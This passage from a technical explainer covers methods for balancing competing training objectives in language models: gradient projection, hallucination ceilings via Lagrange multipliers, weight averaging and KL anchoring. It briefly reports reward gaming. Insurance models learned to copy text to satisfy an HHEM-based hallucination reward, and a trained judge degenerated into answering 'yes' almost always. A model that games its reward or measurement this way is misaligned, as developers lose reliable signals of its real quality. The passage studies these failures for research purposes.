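Projection turns a loss of accuracy into a gain, but consistency improves more slowly. If the conflict is sharp enough, the lower-priority objective can get worse. For example, with $g_c = (-2, 1)$, giving accuracy priority produces the direction $(1, 1)$, which lowers consistency. The symmetric version never lowers either of two objectives to first order. With three or more, PCGrad's result can still oppose one of them and depends on the order of the projections, as *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) points out. These guarantees also apply only to a very small step along the true gradients, while training uses noisy estimates and an optimizer that rescales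 the step.

*ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines projection with a rule for gradients that agree. When two compatible gradients are simply added, the longer one dominates. ORPG shifts the sum towards a more even mixture, in which gradients with lengths of 9 and 1 would contribute in the ratio 3 to 1. It shifts the sum further when the two directions are closer.

Averaged over three training runs from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, ORPG scored higher than GRPO and GDPO on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Most of the improvement came from the rule for compatible gradients, and projection added less. In mathematics, where correctness had priority over brevity, ORPG reached 56.4% on AIME 2024 with answers averaging 4,613 tokens, while GRPO reached 42.2% with 2,541 tokens. ORPG therefore kept more accuracy by shortening answers less. It also compared lengths only among correct answers, which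 can protect accuracy even without projection.

The weakest evidence for projection comes from *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective*, in which Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model at the Chinese retailer JD.com to select and explain terms on product pages. Projection alone raised completeness from 59.6% to 63.6% but lowered accuracy from 62.5% to 61.2%, although both were supposed to have priority. The paper's formula splits the summed gradient into perpendicular components and then adds them back together, which returns the same gradient and may explain why projection had so little effect.

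Most of the benefit came from a second step, which limits how far the update can go in each of those directions. Mao and colleagues set the limits by computing gradients on prompts that stress completeness, accuracy or coverage. This step alone raised completeness to 90.2% and accuracy to 72.8%.

Developers can also project or balance gradients without reward models. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) applies a related method, CAGrad, to pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with separate pairs for each objective.

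### Setting a ceiling on hallucination

Instead of an exchange rate, a developer can set a limit. Let $J_c$ be the model's expected consistency, $J_h$ its hallucination rate and $d$ the highest acceptable rate. The problem is to maximise $J_c$ subject to $J_h \le d$. The usual method combines the two in a Lagrangian,

$$\mathcal{L} = J_c - \lambda\,(J_h - d),$$

and updates the multiplier $\lambda$ as training goes on:

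$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_h - d)\big).$$

With a ceiling of 10% and $\eta = 2$, a hallucination rate of 16% raises $\lambda$ by 0.12, so the next update penalizes hallucination more. A rate of 8% lowers $\lambda$ by 0.04. If training settles with $\lambda$ above zero, the hallucination rate equals the ceiling, and $\lambda$ is the weight on hallucination, relative to reward, needed to keep it there.

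The ceiling has no effect until the hallucination rate reaches it, so a model that starts at 5% can double its rate under a 10% ceiling. To rule out a trade-off in the sense used earlier, the ceiling has to be no higher than the starting rate. The ceiling also applies to an average, so the rate can rise on medical questions if it falls on geography questions.

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, is an early use of this approach in language models. It trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximises the helpfulness score subject to a limit on the harm score. In a 2025 successor, *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, the multiplier rose while harm was above the limit and fell once it was below. A looser limit made the model more helpful but also more harmful, so the developer still had to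 decide how much harm to accept.

GRPO complicates this method because it divides the combined reward by its standard deviation. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that the multiplier's effective size becomes

$$\tilde\lambda = \lambda\,\frac{\sigma_h}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the hallucination score within the group and $\sigma$ that of the combined reward. The same $\lambda$ therefore has a different effect on every prompt. If all the rollouts for a prompt are equally consistent, the multiplier cancels out, as a small weight did in the earlier example.

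To fix this, they normalise each score before applying the multipliers, much as GDPO does. They make the weights add up to 1, which stops the multiplier from growing without limit if the model can't reach the ceiling. In that case, the constraint takes nearly all the weight and training largely ignores the main reward. In a grid game, a driving simulation and a mathematics task, their version stayed within its limits more reliably than one that combined the scores first, with equal or better task performance.

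*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) solves the normalisation problem differently, by leaving out the division so that the update follows the gradient of the Lagrangian. It also gives each spending budget its own multiplier. That design would also work for hallucination, with a separate ceiling for each subject.

A ceiling on the hallucination rate is only as reliable as the measurement of that rate. If a judge misses 30% of hallucinations, a measured rate of 10% is really about 14%. Zhu and colleagues based their first reward for the insurance models on HHEM, the same test they used to report hallucination, so a ceiling on that score would also have allowed the copying that the models learned.

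Developers can also apply a limit after training. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that caps how often a model hallucinates as it generates answers, without changing the model.

### Averaging separately trained models

Another approach is to train one copy of the model on each objective and average their parameters. Ramé and colleagues proposed this for language models in 2023 under the name "rewarded soups". If $\theta_c$ and $\theta_f$ are the parameters after training for consistency and for accuracy, the combined model is

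$$\theta = (1-a)\,\theta_c + a\,\theta_f.$$

The copies have to start from the same model, because parameters from unrelated models don't correspond to one another. The developer can pick $a$ after training and test many values without retraining.

If the changes are small, averaging mixes the effects of the two runs in roughly the same proportions. In the hypothetical runs of the previous section, accuracy-only training raised accuracy by 10 points and consistency by 6, while consistency-only training lowered accuracy by 3 points and raised consistency by 25. An equal mixture would then gain about 3.5 points of accuracy and 15.5 of consistency. Accuracy would not fall below its starting value if $a$, the accuracy-only model's share of the mixture, was at least 3/13, or about 23%. This approximation can fail for larger changes, so every mixture needs testing. Averaging also requires a full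 training run for each objective.

### Holding some answers in place

GRPO's ordinary KL penalty applies to the prompts used in training, so it discourages wanted changes as well as unwanted ones. In November 2026, Liao and colleagues (a different team from the one that developed MOA) published a method that applies the penalty only where the model should stay the same.

One study found that judge models can miss violations when given many rules at once. In one conversation, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the assistant said it was generally considered safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but none when given all 57 rules. Across six judge models, such inconsistency rose from about 10–30% of conversations with two rules to 40–80% with all 57.

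To train Gemma-4-31B, the researchers first had the original model judge each rule separately, twice. For rule $i$, let $q_i$ be the share of those judgments that were not "yes" (a violation) and $n_i$ the share that were "no". The reward for the verdict on the full set was

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - \prod_i q_i & \text{for "yes",} \\ \prod_i q_i - \prod_i n_i & \text{for "unsure",} \\ \prod_i n_i & \text{for "no".} \end{cases}$$

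To keep the judgments of single rules from shifting, Liao and colleagues switched off the ordinary KL penalty and added one on prompts that contain a single rule:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)\right].$$

Here $A$ is the set of token positions in the original model's own answer, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the model being trained. This is a forward KL penalty, which is large when the trained model gives a low probability to text the original model would often write.

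Inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%, while 36.4% of the overall verdicts changed but only 3.7% of the single-rule judgments did. The model also used an average of 2,200 tokens to reason about the full set, instead of 1,600.

On Qwen3-8B, the same method substantially reduced inconsistency, but it changed 81.6% of the model's overall verdicts, and the model ended up answering "yes" almost every time. The anchor kept single-rule judgments fairly stable, with 10.3% of them changing, but it did not keep the overall verdicts informative.

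The reward itself may push in that direction. If a judge checks a harmless conversation against 57 rules, with an independent 2% chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.98^{57}$, or 68%. Training would then reward "yes" for most harmless conversations. Liao and colleagues found that random variation between repeated judgments did not explain most of the original inconsistency, but that doesn't rule out a judge that is consistently too strict about individual rules.

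The study had no answer key and did not test whether a more consistent judge is better for training other models. Its main results include no run without the forward KL penalty, so they can't show how much of the stability came from the penalty.

Changing the rules instead of the model improved consistency. With the judge unchanged, two automatically revised sets of rules moved 17.8% and 21.4% of the test conversations from inconsistent to consistent, while 4.0% moved from consistent to inconsistent. Both revised sets specified which rules take precedence.

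### What each method needs

| Method | What the developer has to supply | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| fixed weights | an exchange rate | one training run per setting |
| SAW | scores whose relative spread is meaningful | almost none |
| MOA | scores steady enough to show a trend | some rollouts go unused |
| gradient projection | an order of priority, or equal standing | a separate gradient for each objective |
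| constraint | a ceiling and a reliable measure of the rate | tuning how fast the multiplier moves |
| weight averaging | a mixture, chosen after training | one training run per objective |
| anchoring | prompts on which the original answers are worth keeping | extra computation on those prompts |

A constraint suits developers who can measure hallucination well and know how much is acceptable. Projection suits those who can rank the objectives but can't put a number on either. Developers who haven't decided which objective matters more can use weight averaging and choose after seeing the results. SAW takes little enough computation to add to most runs, but it doesn't guarantee that it will preserve performance on any objective. Of the experiments described here, only the judge-model study rewarded logical consistency, so the support for using the other methods to protect accuracy from a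 consistency reward comes from their mathematics and from results with other objectives.

Every method except anchoring needs a score for the objective it protects. Anchoring needs only the original model's answers, but checking whether it worked still requires a score. In the MOA experiments, a model trained on all three rewards scored 0.90 for following the higher-priority instruction, while an otherwise similar model trained only on style scored 0.35.

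A model can also solve the constrained problem above by answering "I don't know" to every question. It then never contradicts itself or hallucinates, so it reaches maximum consistency under any ceiling on hallucinations. To exclude this solution, the developer also has to measure correct answers and set a minimum for them.
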